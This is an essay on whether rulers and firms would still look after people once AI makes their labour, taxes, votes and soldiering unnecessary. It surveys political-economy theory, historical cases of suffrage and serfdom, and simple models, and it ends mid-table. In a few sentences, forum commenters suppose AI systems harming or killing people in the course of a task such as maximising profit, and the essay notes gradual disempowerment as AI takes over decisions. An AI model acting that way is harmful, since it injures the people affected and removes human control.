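# Whether powerful actors' values would change once they no longer depend on ordinary people

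## What the question asks

Rulers, states and owners of wealth have long needed large numbers of people to farm, staff factories, pay taxes, serve in armies and, in democracies, vote. That need gives them a practical reason to keep people fed, schooled and reasonably content. Advances in artificial intelligence might end it. If machines replaced workers and soldiers, whoever controlled the machines could do without most of the population and would lose that practical reason to look after it. The question is whether powerful people would have other motives to protect everyone else's welfare. Political science, history, psychology and moral philosophy all bear on this question, and they point to different answers.

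*Powerful actors* are people and organisations, such as rulers, states, large firms and their owners, that have enough wealth, force or official authority to decide how others live. *Ordinary people* are everyone whose welfare depends largely on those decisions. *Labour-replacing AI* means AI and robots that do nearly all paid work better or more cheaply than people can.

### The claim and the reply

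Drago and Laine give the pessimistic answer in their essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (April 2025): "Powerful actors don't care about you out of the goodness of their heart." They argue that powerful actors, meaning large organisations like states and corporations, care about people for two reasons. People bring a return through taxes or profits, and they affect who keeps power by voting or by posing a credible threat to a regime. Labour-replacing AI would remove the return, and Drago and Laine expect it to remove most of the threat as well.

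A commenter on the online forum LessWrong objected to that sentence in an earlier version of the essay. The commenter wrote that nobody can generally pay a legislator 400 dollars to kill a person who pays no taxes and doesn't vote. Fear of prison or scandal is part of the reason, but the commenter thought most legislators would refuse even without those fears, because they would find it distasteful to kill someone with their own hands. An agent that cared only about revenue and power would accept. If the killing took a dollar's worth of its attention, it would still gain 399 dollars. The commenter thought politicians are mostly not like this, but feared that AI systems might be.

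Others in the thread answered that distance makes harm easy. One wrote that most shoppers would rather buy a $5 T-shirt made for starvation wages by a child on the other side of the world than a $100 shirt made by a well-paid local worker. Legislators sleep soundly after passing laws that do a lot of harm. An owner who tells an AI to raise profits can still claim a clean conscience if the AI ends up killing people along the way. Another reply cited the 2021 expansion of the US child tax credit, a payment to families with children. The expansion lifted 3.7 million children out of poverty, and the first payments cut the share of low-income families without enough food by about a quarter. Congress let the expansion lapse, and child poverty jumped the following year.

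The tax credit is an awkward example for both sides. The parents could vote and their children would grow up to pay taxes, so both of Drago and Laine's reasons applied, yet the programme still ended. The case illustrates that refusing to kill someone takes much less concern for them than agreeing to provide for them. A legislator who would never harm a stranger for money may still vote to leave that stranger without an income, and the future Drago and Laine describe is mostly one of neglect. The 400-dollar bribe is also only a thought experiment. It makes a total absence of concern hard to believe, but it doesn't show how much concern there is.

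### How the argument runs

Set out as premises, the argument of the essays goes roughly like this:

1. Powerful actors look after ordinary people because people bring them a return or can affect who holds power.
2. Labour-replacing AI gives a better return than people do on nearly every paid task.
3. So spending on people's productive capacity stops paying.
4. The same technology lets a state watch its population closely and defend itself without recruiting from it.
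5. So people also lose most of their hold over who keeps power.
6. Therefore powerful actors stop looking after ordinary people, except out of charity.

Premises 2 and 3 rest on an account of why rich countries treat their citizens as they do. A government that taxes work collects more when its people are more productive, so it builds schools and roads, runs fair courts and pays for a safety net that lets people take risks. Similarly, Silicon Valley companies gave their engineers free meals and laundry because rivals wanted to hire the same people. On this account, once AI does the work, states would draw their revenue from AI companies and the firms that use them, and those firms would trade largely with one another. Drago and Laine suggest tracking the share of government revenue that comes from taxes on companies. In 2022 that share averaged 11.5% across members of the OECD, a club of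 mostly rich countries. A large rise would be a sign that governments no longer depended on their people's earnings.

They use schools to illustrate the consequences. Parents may still want human teachers for their children, but a state that no longer profits from educated workers has no incentive to fund the teaching. A state that taxed its AI firms to pay everyone a basic income might also fall behind states that let the firms keep the money.

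For premise 4, they borrow the sociologist Michael Mann's term "infrastructural power", meaning a state's capacity to reach into society and carry out its decisions there. They expect AI to increase this capacity so much that a regime could spot nearly every serious threat, and they think cheap autonomous drones could make armed uprisings hopeless. One LessWrong reader was less sure, arguing that keeping poor people poor is easier than taking away an income they already have, and that the owners of very profitable AI might pay for modest welfare to avoid unrest. Welfare paid for that reason would last as long as unrest remained a danger.

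The argument is weakest on voting, because automating an economy does not by itself end elections. Drago and Laine accept this. They think any escape probably requires democracy, and they cite Norway, a stable democracy before it found oil, as a country whose institutions held. A pessimist on LessWrong agreed that people in a healthy democracy could vote their way out, but thought that democracy depends on the economic and military importance of the masses and would not outlast it. Another imagined the rich discarding one useless class at a time while promising the rest that they were safe. Neither offered evidence. If the pessimists are right, premise 5 follows from the loss of work alone, but if democratic institutions can rest on something else, the premise needs a separate argument.

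The larger difficulty is the word "because" in premise 1. The premise supports the full conclusion if "because" means "only because", but the legislator who turns down 400 dollars is evidence against that version of the premise. "Largely because" is much easier to accept but supports a weaker conclusion. Treatment would get worse by however much the need had contributed to it, and the outcome would depend on how strong the other reasons for treating people well were.

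Drago and Laine do not hold consistently to the stronger reading. Elsewhere in the series they give three explanations for why states have come to care more about people over the past few centuries. The first is moral and political change after the Enlightenment, above all the rise of liberalism and individualism. The second is affluence and technology. Most pre-industrial societies were so poor that a serious effort to help the poor would have bankrupted them, and effective medicine did not exist. The third is incentives, since free, prosperous and educated populations made states strong. AI would help a great deal with affluence but reverse the incentives. Drago and Laine say only that it will have "some complicated effect" on moral ideas.

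If liberal ideas spread mainly because they suited industrial states, they may fade when they no longer suit anyone powerful. If they also have influence independent of those interests, a rich society might keep acting on them without any incentive to do so, and with less sacrifice than before. Drago and Laine lean towards thinking that incentives prevail in the long run, but they grant that culture and institutions have a lot of inertia and that the pull of incentives is "not absolute".

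The length of the long run came up in the LessWrong comments on *The Intelligence Curse*. One reader thought the series put far too much weight on slow economic forces. If people lose control of their future to other people, the reader argued, the cause is more likely to be an AI-assisted coup, propaganda or lobbying than a lack of economic power. The authors replied that selection among states speeds up when everything else does, and that its effects can build up unseen and then appear all at once in a crisis, as when the world wars rapidly changed how industrial states were organised. They also said that leaders who foresee the incentives can act on them before selection forces them to, and that coups and lobbying both become easier once the population has no economic role. The reader responded that fast progress and crises favour coups and propaganda at least as much, and so give no reason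 to put economic power first. That seems fair as a point about priorities, but it doesn't resolve the question of motives, because anyone who seized power with AI would face the same choice about how to treat people they did not need.

### Kinds of need and kinds of concern

*Dependence* is a powerful actor's need for ordinary people's work, taxes, military service, votes or consent. These needs can end at different times. The need for work and the need for taxes on it would probably end together, but a country might automate its offices years before it could fight without soldiers. The need for votes ends when someone abolishes elections or makes them meaningless. The need for consent ends only when strikes, riots and mass disobedience can no longer hurt the people in charge. Firms also need customers, but wages pay for much of what customers buy, so Drago and Laine expect that need to fade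 soon after jobs disappear.

*Instrumental concern* is looking after people because it brings the carer revenue, strength or safety. *Intrinsic concern* is caring about their welfare for its own sake. Drago and Laine cite Adam Smith's remark that we do not owe our dinner to the benevolence of the butcher, the brewer or the baker, which shows how well instrumental concern can work. The remark does not imply that bakers lack intrinsic concern. A health minister who builds a children's hospital may want future taxpayers and may also be glad that the children live, and she may not know herself which motive would have been enough. While the need for taxpayers lasts, both motives are reasons to build the hospital, so good treatment today is poor evidence of how powerful actors will treat people they no longer need.

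Organisations complicate this because a ministry or a company has no feelings. Its concern can only be what its decision-makers care about, shaped by rules, rivals and careers. The LessWrong commenter with the 400 dollars took the generous view that the people who steer large organisations have some goodness in them, so the organisations do too, "even if only a little". Drago and Laine write mostly about the pressures on the organisation. Both could be right, since a parliament full of decent people can still underfund a programme that no member would personally take away from a child.

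### Four possibilities that look alike

Suppose that dependence ends and treatment gets worse. An observer who saw only this could not tell whether anyone's values had changed. A line of algebra helps to separate the cases. Let an actor help someone whenever

*r* + *v* × *g* > *c*,

where *c* is what the help costs the actor, *r* is the return the actor gets from it, *g* is the good it does the recipient, and *v* is the weight the actor gives to that good for its own sake. Instrumental concern works through *r* and intrinsic concern through *v*. The end of dependence takes *r* to zero.

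Suppose help costs an actor $100, brings a return of $80, and does good that the actor values at $40. The actor helps because the benefits total $120, which is more than the cost. Without the return, only $40 of benefit is left, so the actor stops helping despite caring exactly as much as before. This is *lost incentive*. The actor would start helping again if the cost fell below $40.

Under *exposed indifference*, *v* was zero from the beginning. The actor helped only for the return of 120, and now that the return has gone, the actor will not help if helping costs anything. Here, too, no one's values have changed, but other people can now see what the actor's values are.

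In a *change of heart*, the same people stay in charge but their *v* falls. They might, for instance, stop meeting people they no longer employ, or come to see them as a burden. In a *change of hands*, people with a lower *v* take over the decisions, through inheritance, an election, a coup or a corporate takeover, without anyone having to change their mind. AI systems might also take over the decisions piece by piece, as in the scenario some researchers call gradual disempowerment.

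*Value drift* is a change over time in what an actor, or a line of successors, cares about for its own sake. Only a change of heart and a change of hands count as drift. If the true explanation were lost incentive or exposed indifference, powerful actors' values would not have changed, but ordinary people might still be destitute.

| Possibility | When treatment worsens | Help that costs almost nothing and brings no return |
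|---|---|---|
| Lost incentive | As soon as the return goes | Continues |
| Exposed indifference | As soon as the return goes | Never happened, unless someone useful was watching |
| Change of heart | Gradually, after the need has gone | Dwindles among the same people |
| Change of hands | At a succession or takeover | Changes with the people in charge |

Whether someone useful is watching matters because a ruler can feed people he does not need in order to reassure people he does, so helping the "useless" can still benefit him. Gifts that nobody hears about are better evidence of intrinsic concern, as is help for people whose fate none of his supporters would notice. Timing can also mislead, because an actor who expects to stop needing people may cut back on help early. Detecting a change in values requires following the same individuals before and after they become independent of others.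 Comparing powerful people with everyone else is not enough, since those who reach the top may have cared less to begin with.

The distinction matters in practice because each case calls for a different remedy. If the problem is lost incentive, reducing what powerful actors must give up to help people would make a large difference. It would achieve nothing if those actors had been indifferent all along, and people would then need rights that someone else could enforce. Early promises might protect people against a later change in the actors' values, provided the promises remained binding after the actors no longer wanted to keep them.

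### How far the need has gone by December 2026

People's work is still largely needed, although AI's abilities are growing fast. When Drago and Laine wrote, the length of tasks that AI could complete was doubling every seven months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November report from the evaluation group METR, concluded that the abilities that matter for AI research are still rising fast and are getting harder to measure. METR has added much longer tasks to its tests and finds that some abilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models did worse at work that calls for judgement than at coding. When METR had them design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful. US unemployment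 was 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.1%, and employers had 7.7 million vacancies in October, as Sellers (2026) reported in *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*. The low rate somewhat overstates the strength of the job market, because it fell as people left the workforce, which shrank by a million over the year according to Rainey's *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (2026). Even so, one economist whom Rainey quotes thought the country was at or near full employment and short of workers. Votes still matter too. Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026) noted that the Democrats were weeks away from taking control of Congress after winning the midterm elections.

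## How needing people makes rulers look after them

For decades, political economists have argued that selfish rulers look after the people they govern because they need revenue, support or soldiers from them. Each of these explanations also implies something about what a ruler would do once that need was gone.

### Revenue

In the 1920s, warlords controlled much of China, taxed it heavily and pocketed much of the proceeds. One of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, also used his army to suppress bandits, and most people in his territory apparently preferred him to the bandits, even though bandits moved on and he stayed. Reading about Feng led the economist Mancur Olson to an explanation, which he published in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993). A roving bandit takes whatever he can carry, since he gains nothing by leaving it behind. A "stationary bandit", who holds a territory and steals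 through regular taxes, gains more by taking only part, because people who keep some of their output go on producing. He also gains by stopping others from robbing or killing his taxpayers, and by paying for anything that raises taxable income enough to bring in more tax than he spends.

Suppose a ruler takes a share *t* of national income in taxes, and spending on public goods such as roads, courts and policing raises that income. He pays the whole cost of these goods but keeps only *t* of each extra dollar of income, so he stops spending when the last dollar spent adds 1/*t* dollars to national income. If he takes a third, he will build a road that adds $3 or more for every dollar it costs, but not one that adds $2, even though the country would gain from it. Olson calls the ruler's stake in the country's output an "encompassing interest".

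A democratic majority has a larger stake in national income than an autocrat does, because it earns wages and profits as well as controlling taxes. Olson's example again uses a tax rate of one third, which he supposes raises the most revenue. At that rate, the last dollar of tax lowers national income by three dollars. An autocrat loses a third of those three dollars in revenue, so he breaks even. A majority that also earns a third of national income in the market loses another dollar in earnings, so it prefers a lower tax. McGuire and Olson (1996), in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, proved in general that such a majority redistributes less to itself than an autocrat would.

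If AI did the work, Olson's autocrat would care about national income as much as ever, but schools and clinics would no longer add much to it, while power stations might. Olson compares this ruler to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle. A rancher who switched to growing wheat would have no reason to water them. In a democracy, a majority who earned nothing in the market would have no earnings to lose from high taxes, so by Olson's reasoning they would tax the owners of the machines as heavily as an autocrat would. The owners would then have a stronger reason than before to get rid of elections.

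The ruler's time horizon also matters. A ruler who expects to fall within the year gains by seizing any asset worth more than the taxes it would yield in that year, and Olson says he then behaves like a roving bandit again. No court can hold an absolute ruler to a promise not to. Labour-replacing AI could shorten the horizon even for a ruler who was secure in power. A five-year-old takes well over a decade to become a taxpayer, so a government that expected to need few workers by then might stop gaining from primary schools while it still needed every adult.

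Real rulers may not calculate like this. Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) objects that much of Olson's argument treats the bandit as something like a profit-maximising firm, and gives Stalin and Mao as examples of stationary bandits. Both held power for decades and presided over famines that killed millions of the peasants who fed their states. Olson knew that autocrats spend heavily on armies, prestige and conquest, but his theory still implies that they will protect their tax base. The famines show that being needed did not always keep people safe in the past. Needing people gives a ruler a reason to treat them well, but he may ignore it or force them to work, as slaveholders did.

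### A ruler with both motives

Olson's ruler cares only about what he can collect. A small model adds some concern for people's welfare. A ruler with 100 units of wealth spends *g* on the population and chooses *g* to make this as large as possible:

100 − *g* + 20 ln *g* + 5 ln *g*

The first part, 100 − *g*, is what he keeps. The term with the 20 is the return he gets from people's work and loyalty, and the term with the 5 is his intrinsic concern. The natural logarithm, ln, makes each extra unit of help worth less than the one before. One more unit of spending costs him 1 and brings him 25/*g*, so he stops at *g* = 25, where the two are equal.

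If machines then supply the work and keep order, the term with the 20 disappears. One more unit of spending now brings 5/*g*, and the best *g* is 5. This is a case of lost incentive, because the ruler has cut his spending on people by four fifths while his concern for them still has a weight of 5. Other rulers could have spent the same 25 for different reasons.

| Weight on the return | Weight on people's welfare | Spending while the ruler needs people | Spending afterwards |
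|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 25 | 5 |
| 25 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| 10 | 15 | 25 | 15 |

While these three rulers needed people, nobody could tell them apart from their behavior. Their spending could also fall gradually. If AI took over half of what people did for the first ruler, the weight he puts on the return would fall to 10 and his spending to 15.

The numbers are invented, and some of the results come from using a logarithm. It makes the first bit of help extremely valuable, so a ruler with any concern for the population always gives something. It also makes the ruler's wealth irrelevant, since he would still spend 5 units if he had 10,000. Under some other formulas, giving grows with wealth, which leaves the population better off.

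### The people a ruler must keep happy

In *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), the political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow assume that leaders want above all to stay in office. Their *selectorate theory* uses the sizes of two groups. The *selectorate* is everyone who has some say in choosing the leader and could become one of the leader's supporters. The *winning coalition* is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in office. In a military regime the coalition may be a few dozen officers, and in a two-party democracy it is roughly half the voters.

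Suppose a leader has a million dollars to spend on keeping supporters loyal. With a coalition of 100, each supporter can get $10,000, so private gifts work very well. With a coalition of a million, each would get one dollar, and the leader would buy far more loyalty by spending the money on a water system worth $50 to every household. People outside the coalition would also get the water, although the leader didn't build it for them.

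A leader can spend less on supporters when the coalition he needs to stay in power is small relative to the selectorate, the group from which it is drawn. A supporter who helps a rival to power may not get a place in the rival's coalition. If rulers draw 100 supporters from a selectorate of 10,000, his chance is about one in a hundred, so he stays loyal for a small reward and the leader keeps the rest of the money. If the coalition is half the selectorate, his chance is one in two, and the leader has to give him more to keep him loyal.

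AI could shrink the coalition a dictator has to satisfy, because automated police and clerks would replace some of the officers and officials in it. In a democracy, electoral law sets the size of the coalition. But a leader with a smaller coalition can keep more for himself, so leaders always have some reason to want one. Whether they can get it depends on what stops them from rewriting electoral law, which the history of how ordinary people got the vote helps explain.

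### The vote as a promise

*Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that the rich elites who controlled parliaments extended the vote because they feared revolution and had no other credible way to buy it off, even though the new voters would then tax them. An elite can hand out money while it is frightened, but everyone knows that it will want to stop once the threat has passed. The vote gives people a say over taxes even after that. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), in its background paper for that year's economics prize, uses this kind of commitment problem to explain why harmful institutions often persist once rulers have set them up.

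In the model, the poor are able to revolt in any given year with probability *q*. A revolt always succeeds, but it destroys part of the country's wealth and leaves the elite with nothing. Once everyone knows whether the poor can revolt that year, the elite either extends the vote permanently or keeps power and sets a tax that pays for equal transfers to everyone. If the poor can revolt, they then decide whether to do so.

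Some simple numbers, chosen to fit the model's conditions, illustrate how it works. A poor person earns 10 a year, the heaviest workable tax on the rich would add 5, and a revolt would give each poor person 13 a year from then on. Democracy gives 15 every year, so the poor prefer it to revolt. An elite that keeps power pays the extra 5 only in years when it fears a revolt. If the poor can threaten one this year, they get 15 now and can expect 10 + 5*q* in each later year, where *q* is the chance that they can threaten the elite in a given year. If they value each year's income at 90% of the year before, this averages 10.5 + 4.5*q*, which exceeds the 13 from revolting only if *q* is above about 0.56. Poor people who can threaten the elite eight years in ten will settle for transfers, which give them an average of 14.1. If they can do so only one year in ten, the average is 10.95, and the elite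 must give them the vote or face a revolt.

In 2018 Acemoglu and Robinson posted a correction to the paper. The calculation above assumes the elite only ever offers transfers. An elite could also offer transfers now and delay extending the vote, because poor people who expect to get the vote at the next crisis may accept transfers in the current one if crises come often enough.

Surprisingly, this means that well-organised people get benefits, while people who seldom have a chance to revolt get power. Acemoglu and Robinson think this fits nineteenth-century Europe. Germany had by far the largest socialist party, and its rulers built a welfare state while a Prussian oligarchy kept control. Britain and France had weaker labour movements and extended the vote. South Korea and Taiwan may have later followed the German pattern. After the communists won in mainland China, South Korea redistributed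 half its farmland and Taiwan about a quarter, and neither became a democracy until much later.

If surveillance and armed drones made revolt impossible, *q* would be zero and the elite in this model would offer neither money nor votes. Before that, there might be a period when people could still strike or riot but could see that they would soon lose the ability. The model suggests that they should then hold out for something harder to take back than an income that lasts only while the owners of AI fear unrest.

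But the vote is hard to take back in the model only because Acemoglu and Robinson assume that nobody can withdraw it. They defend this by arguing that excluding people becomes harder once they have votes and parties. Much of that difficulty presumably comes from people's ability to resist, which automated force would reduce. The assumption can fail even without such technology, as it did in France. The revolution of 1848 gave all men the vote, but a law of 1850 took it away from 2.8 million of them, and Louis Napoleon seized power the next year.

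### Did fear widen the vote in Britain?

Britain extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884, and there is good evidence that fear of revolution played a part. The first reform followed two decades of riots. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced it, opposed universal suffrage and told parliament that he was "reforming to preserve, not to overthrow". In the 1850s, after the Chartist mass movement had faded, Lord John Russell tried several times to give better-off workers the vote, but the House of Commons was largely hostile. A sharp recession and riots in Hyde Park in 1866 changed members' minds, and the 1867 act increased the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* points out that Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands also brought in democratic reforms after the 1848 revolutions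 in France and parts of Germany.

In *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?*, Lizzeri and Persico (2004) argue that elites could have reason to share the vote even when nobody threatened them. When few people could vote, politicians won elections by giving jobs and favours to the small number of voters who might switch sides. The other voters, who were most of the elite, paid for these favours and got poor public services. A larger electorate made it too expensive to win by favours, so politicians had to compete by offering things that benefited everyone. Most of the elite could therefore gain by sharing the vote. Selectorate theory describes the same trade-off between gifts and public goods, but here members of the coalition choose to enlarge the coalition.

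In their account, the state of the cities was decisive. Life expectancy in large provincial cities was only 29 years in the 1830s, and cholera killed 32,000 people in England in 1831–32. The statistician William Farr warned in 1838 that epidemics that began in the east end of London spread to the west end. Spending by local governments, much of it on sewers, clean water and paved streets, rose from 17% of all government spending in 1790 to 41% in 1890. Spending on poor relief, which should have risen if the elite had been buying off the poor, fell from 2% of GDP in 1820 to less than 1% for most of the rest of the century.

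The figures count against a simple version of the theory that elites widened the vote to avoid revolution, but less against Acemoglu and Robinson than they first seem to. The 1832 reform left about 23 million people without a vote and mainly benefited the middle classes, who had no reason to want more spent on paupers. Drains were built for voters, while poor relief for people without a vote was cut. Large-scale redistribution came later, under the Liberal governments of 1906–14. Acemoglu and Robinson also cite a rise in taxes from 8% of national product in 1867 to 19% in 1927, but the First World War fell within those years, so the wider vote can't explain all of the rise. Lizzeri and Persico don't deny that unrest played a part. They note that historians disagree about how real the danger was, and quote Prince Albert on the Chartist demonstration of 1848: "We had our revolution yesterday,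 and it ended in smoke." *The Political Economy of Suffrage Reform* gives a different motive, arguing that the Whigs, the party behind the 1832 act, mainly wanted to constrain the executive.

The cholera explanation adds a need that doesn't depend on work, taxes or votes. People benefit from a neighbour's good health even if he has no job, because they are less likely to catch a disease from him. AI that replaced workers would leave this motive in place for as long as rich and poor shared air and water, though the rich might find it cheaper to live apart or protect only themselves.

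Acemoglu and Robinson also consider whether elites extended the vote because their values had changed. They reject this as the main cause, largely because of the timing. Readers across Europe knew the ideas of Rousseau and Paine by the early nineteenth century, but the elites of Germany and Sweden held out until the turmoil at the end of the First World War. Acemoglu and Robinson do attribute votes for women, granted in Britain in 1918 and 1928, mostly to changed attitudes, because the suffragettes never threatened a revolution and the reform had little effect on how much the poor could take from the rich. So even in an account based on self-interest, moral change could decide the matter when little money was at stake.

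In *Democratizing from Within*, Basu, Boix and colleagues use votes in the House of Commons between 1830 and 1928 to study how elite preferences about the franchise changed. Voting records can show when a shift happened and whether the same members changed sides or new members replaced them. They can't show whether members who changed sides did so out of fear or conviction, because the vote is the same either way.

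### Restless peasants in Russia

Russia provides a test with many more cases. In 1864, three years after freeing the serfs, Tsar Alexander II created elected district assemblies called zemstvos, which could levy taxes and pay for local services such as schools and healthcare. Officials in St Petersburg set the number of peasant seats in each district. *Collective Action and Representation in Autocracies* (Castañeda Dower, Finkel and colleagues, 2018) compares those numbers with peasant unrest from 1851 to 1863 across 365 districts. Most theories predict that peasants would get more seats where there had been more unrest. Acemoglu and Robinson's model predicts fewer, because a government that faces a constant threat can use transfers instead of granting seats.

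Peasants got fewer seats where they had been more restless. In a simple comparison that controls for such things as population, soil and distance from Moscow, the difference is small. The peasants' share of seats averaged 41%, and it was about one percentage point lower in a fairly restless district than in a fairly quiet one. But the records of unrest are patchy, and such errors tend to hide a real effect. Castañeda Dower and colleagues therefore used only the part of the unrest that they could predict from how common serfdom had been in a district. With this method, the peasants' share falls from 48.3% to 38.5%. A second predictor, the mixture of religions in a district, gives similar but less precise results.

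The gap between one point and ten is wide. The larger figure is right only if serfdom affected the allocation of seats solely through unrest, but officials might also have given former serfs fewer seats because they thought them unfit to govern. Castañeda Dower and colleagues argue that officials saw the peasantry as a single group, and their result holds when they account for the number of rural schools. The estimated effect has the same direction under both methods, and individual cases fit it. In Solikamsk, in one of the most turbulent areas, the authorities gave the landed gentry more seats than there were nobles eligible to fill them.

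They then checked whether the restless peasants got transfers instead. If the model is right, unrest should have raised spending on peasants more in districts that had no zemstvo, where peasants had no seats to bargain with. They measured this spending by the growth in rural schools between 1860 and 1880, and found that the link between unrest and spending was more negative in those districts. The government seems to have given restless peasants less power without compensating them with schools. It may have compensated them in some other way, or it may have decided not to strengthen people it feared.

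This weakens the idea that ordinary people are safe as long as they can cause trouble. Rulers can answer a threat with concessions or with soldiers, and the tsar had many soldiers. The threat of removal protects people best when rulers would lose more by crushing them than by satisfying them.

### Soldiers

For about a century, great powers needed mass armies drawn from their own people. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) presents figures on the armies of thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000. Before railways, armies had to live largely off the land they crossed, so a very large one would soon have starved. Railways removed that limit. In wartime the average great power had 1.7% of its population under arms in the nineteenth century and 3.4% in the twentieth. The increase began around 1859, when an army first made major use of railways. After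 about 1970, when guided weapons let armies strike from a distance, mobilisation fell back close to its pre-1859 level, although the great powers fought few wars in those years.

Onorato and colleagues find no significant rise in army size or mobilisation across the powers after 1789, although many historians and political scientists credit the French Revolution with inventing the "nation in arms". They do find signs that nationalism made a difference once railways had made huge armies possible. The spread of conscription fits this order. Apart from Prussia and a brief French experiment in the 1790s, conscription that the rich could not buy their way out of came only after railways, reaching Austria in 1868, Russia in 1874 and Britain in 1916.

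Mass armies gave states a direct interest in ordinary people's health. During the Boer War of 1899–1902 the British army turned away many volunteers as physically unfit. The scandal helped bring in school meals in 1906 for children too young to vote or pay income tax.

War also changed which taxes people thought were fair. In *Taxing the Rich* (2016), a study of twenty countries over two centuries, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage argue that democracies tax the rich heavily when people believe the state has favoured the rich in some other way. In mass wars, the state took young men's lives while factory owners profited from the fighting, so it seemed only fair to "conscript" wealth as well. The top rate of US income tax rose from 7% in 1915 to 77% in 1918. On this account, the taxes came from a moral argument about sacrifice, which weakened once states stopped demanding the sacrifice. The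 public could then come to favour lower taxes on the rich even if its sense of fairness had not changed.

Tax rates since then fit the theory fairly well. Britain stopped conscripting men in 1960 and the United States in 1973. By 1988 the top rate of income tax had fallen from 83% to 40% in Britain and from 70% to 28% in the United States. Inflation, competition for investment and a change in economic thinking also contributed to these cuts.

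Welfare states did not shrink in the same way. Average public social spending in OECD countries rose from roughly 15% of GDP in 1980 to about 20% just before the Covid pandemic, while many members ended conscription. France ended its draft around 2001 and still spends about 30% of GDP on social programmes, one of the highest shares in the world. Part of the rise in the OECD average reflects ageing populations and more expensive healthcare, so it doesn't prove that governments became more generous. Some groups also lost support. Poor American families, for example, lost their right to cash aid in 1996. But if governments had kept welfare states mainly because they needed soldiers, those welfare states should have come under serious attack within a generation of conscription ending, and on the whole they survived.

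Someone who believes in incentives can reply that the end of conscription removed only one of the government's needs. Governments still wanted healthy workers, and pensioners still voted in large numbers. In the spending model, suppose soldiering accounted for 5 of the total return of 20. Ending the draft would then cut spending only from 25 to 20, and growth in the number of elderly voters could easily hide the fall. The end of conscription is therefore reassuring about the loss of a single need, but it is much weaker evidence about a future in which several needs disappear within a few years.

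### What the models assume about motives

All these theories assume that rulers are selfish. Olson calls this a "caricature assumption" and defends it partly as fair, since he attributes the same motive to dictators and democratic politicians. The elite in Acemoglu and Robinson's model cares only about its own after-tax income. Leaders in selectorate theory want to stay in office, and Lizzeri and Persico's voters want good public services for themselves. In the spending model's terms, each theory sets the weight on people's welfare to zero and uses the return to explain as much as possible.

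When such a theory succeeds, it shows that a selfish ruler would have done roughly what real rulers did. The real rulers may still have cared about their people, as the example of the three rulers who each spend 25 shows. The theories also assume that preferences stay fixed, which rules out value drift. They therefore exclude a common kind of story, in which a government builds schools to get better workers, and forty years later its voters sincerely believe that every child has a right to an education.

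The selfish and mixed models make different predictions for times when there is no threat of revolt. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the elite sets the tax to zero in any year without a threat. But poor relief continued in the 1850s, at less than 1% of GDP, even though the House of Commons saw no need to extend the vote. This may not have been kindness, since landowners may have wanted to keep labourers alive for the next harvest, and people remembered the riots. Neither reason explains relief for the very old and the permanently disabled, who would never bring in a harvest and were unlikely to lead a revolt.

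## What happened when labour became scarce, or was no longer wanted

In Olson's account, a ruler looks after people because he lives off what they produce. But rulers and landowners could also force people to work for them, and for most of history they did. *The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011) notes that slavery and forced labour were the most common work arrangements in most ancient civilisations, and that feudal obligations governed most European work outside the cities until the nineteenth century. Being needed did not guarantee that workers were treated well.

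### Free land and unfree peasants

Russian peasants could leave their landlords in 1550, but a century later they were serfs. *The Causes of Slavery* (Domar, 1969) offers an economic explanation, using facts from the Russian historian Kliuchevsky. Moscow spent about half of the sixteenth century at war with Poland-Lithuania and Sweden. It could not pay its soldiers out of taxes, so it gave them land and expected them to live off the peasants who worked it. But its conquests along the Volga had opened up vast areas of better soil, and the peasants were leaving.

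Suppose a family can grow ten sacks of grain on free land. It won't work for a landlord for less. Where good land is plentiful, one more family adds only about ten sacks to his harvest, so he has nothing left after paying them. Even if landlords own all the land, they compete for the scarce families and bid the wage back up towards ten. If the state forbids peasants to move, that competition stops, and a landlord whose peasants can survive on five sacks can keep the other five. Russian serfs survived, and even multiplied, while working half their time or less for themselves.

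Domar concluded that any two of free land, free peasants and landowners who don't work can exist together, but never all three. The American North had free land and free farmers, so it had no large class of idle landowners. Russia had free land and idle landowners, so it had serfs.

The hypothesis can't predict which pair a country will get, because that depends on what its government does, and Domar left politics out of the model. In Russia the great magnates wanted peasants to be free to move, since they could lure them away with privileges and protection. The smaller landholders wanted to stop this movement, and they won after Ivan the Terrible and a period of civil war had weakened the magnates.

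Domar's reasoning also works in reverse. As population grows and the land fills up, wages sink towards subsistence. A free worker then costs little more than a slave and is less trouble, so owning people becomes pointless and, in Domar's words, they "become free provided they stay poor". Labour-replacing AI would lower the value of labour much further. Nobody gains by enslaving people whose work is worth nothing, so the powerful would lose one of the oldest motives for cruelty as well as a motive for care.

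### Why scarcity can also free people

Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model adds the worker's alternatives. An employer offers a worker terms backed by a threat. If she refuses, she suffers harm *g* and then leaves for the best life available elsewhere, worth *u*. She therefore accepts anything better than *u* − *g*. If life in a nearby town is worth 10 to her and the employer can do her 4 worth of harm if she leaves, he needs to offer her only 6. They call *g* "guns", but it also covers guards, confiscated identity papers and courts that favour the employer.

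In this model, an employer gets hard work by paying the worker when the work succeeds. The harder she tries, the more often the employer has to pay her, and the more he saves if threats have lowered her pay. So force is most profitable where labour is most valuable. A coerced worker is worse off with a more productive employer, the opposite of what usually happens in a free labour market.

When workers become scarce, the price of what they produce goes up, which makes coercion more attractive. Acemoglu and Wolitzky call this the labour demand effect, and it is Domar's point. Scarcity also improves what workers could earn elsewhere, which makes them harder to hold. This is the outside option effect. Roughly, coercion increases if the value of a worker's output rises by more than the value of her alternatives. Some invented figures show how the same loss of population could have opposite results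 in two places:

| | Value of a worker's output | Value of her best alternative | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
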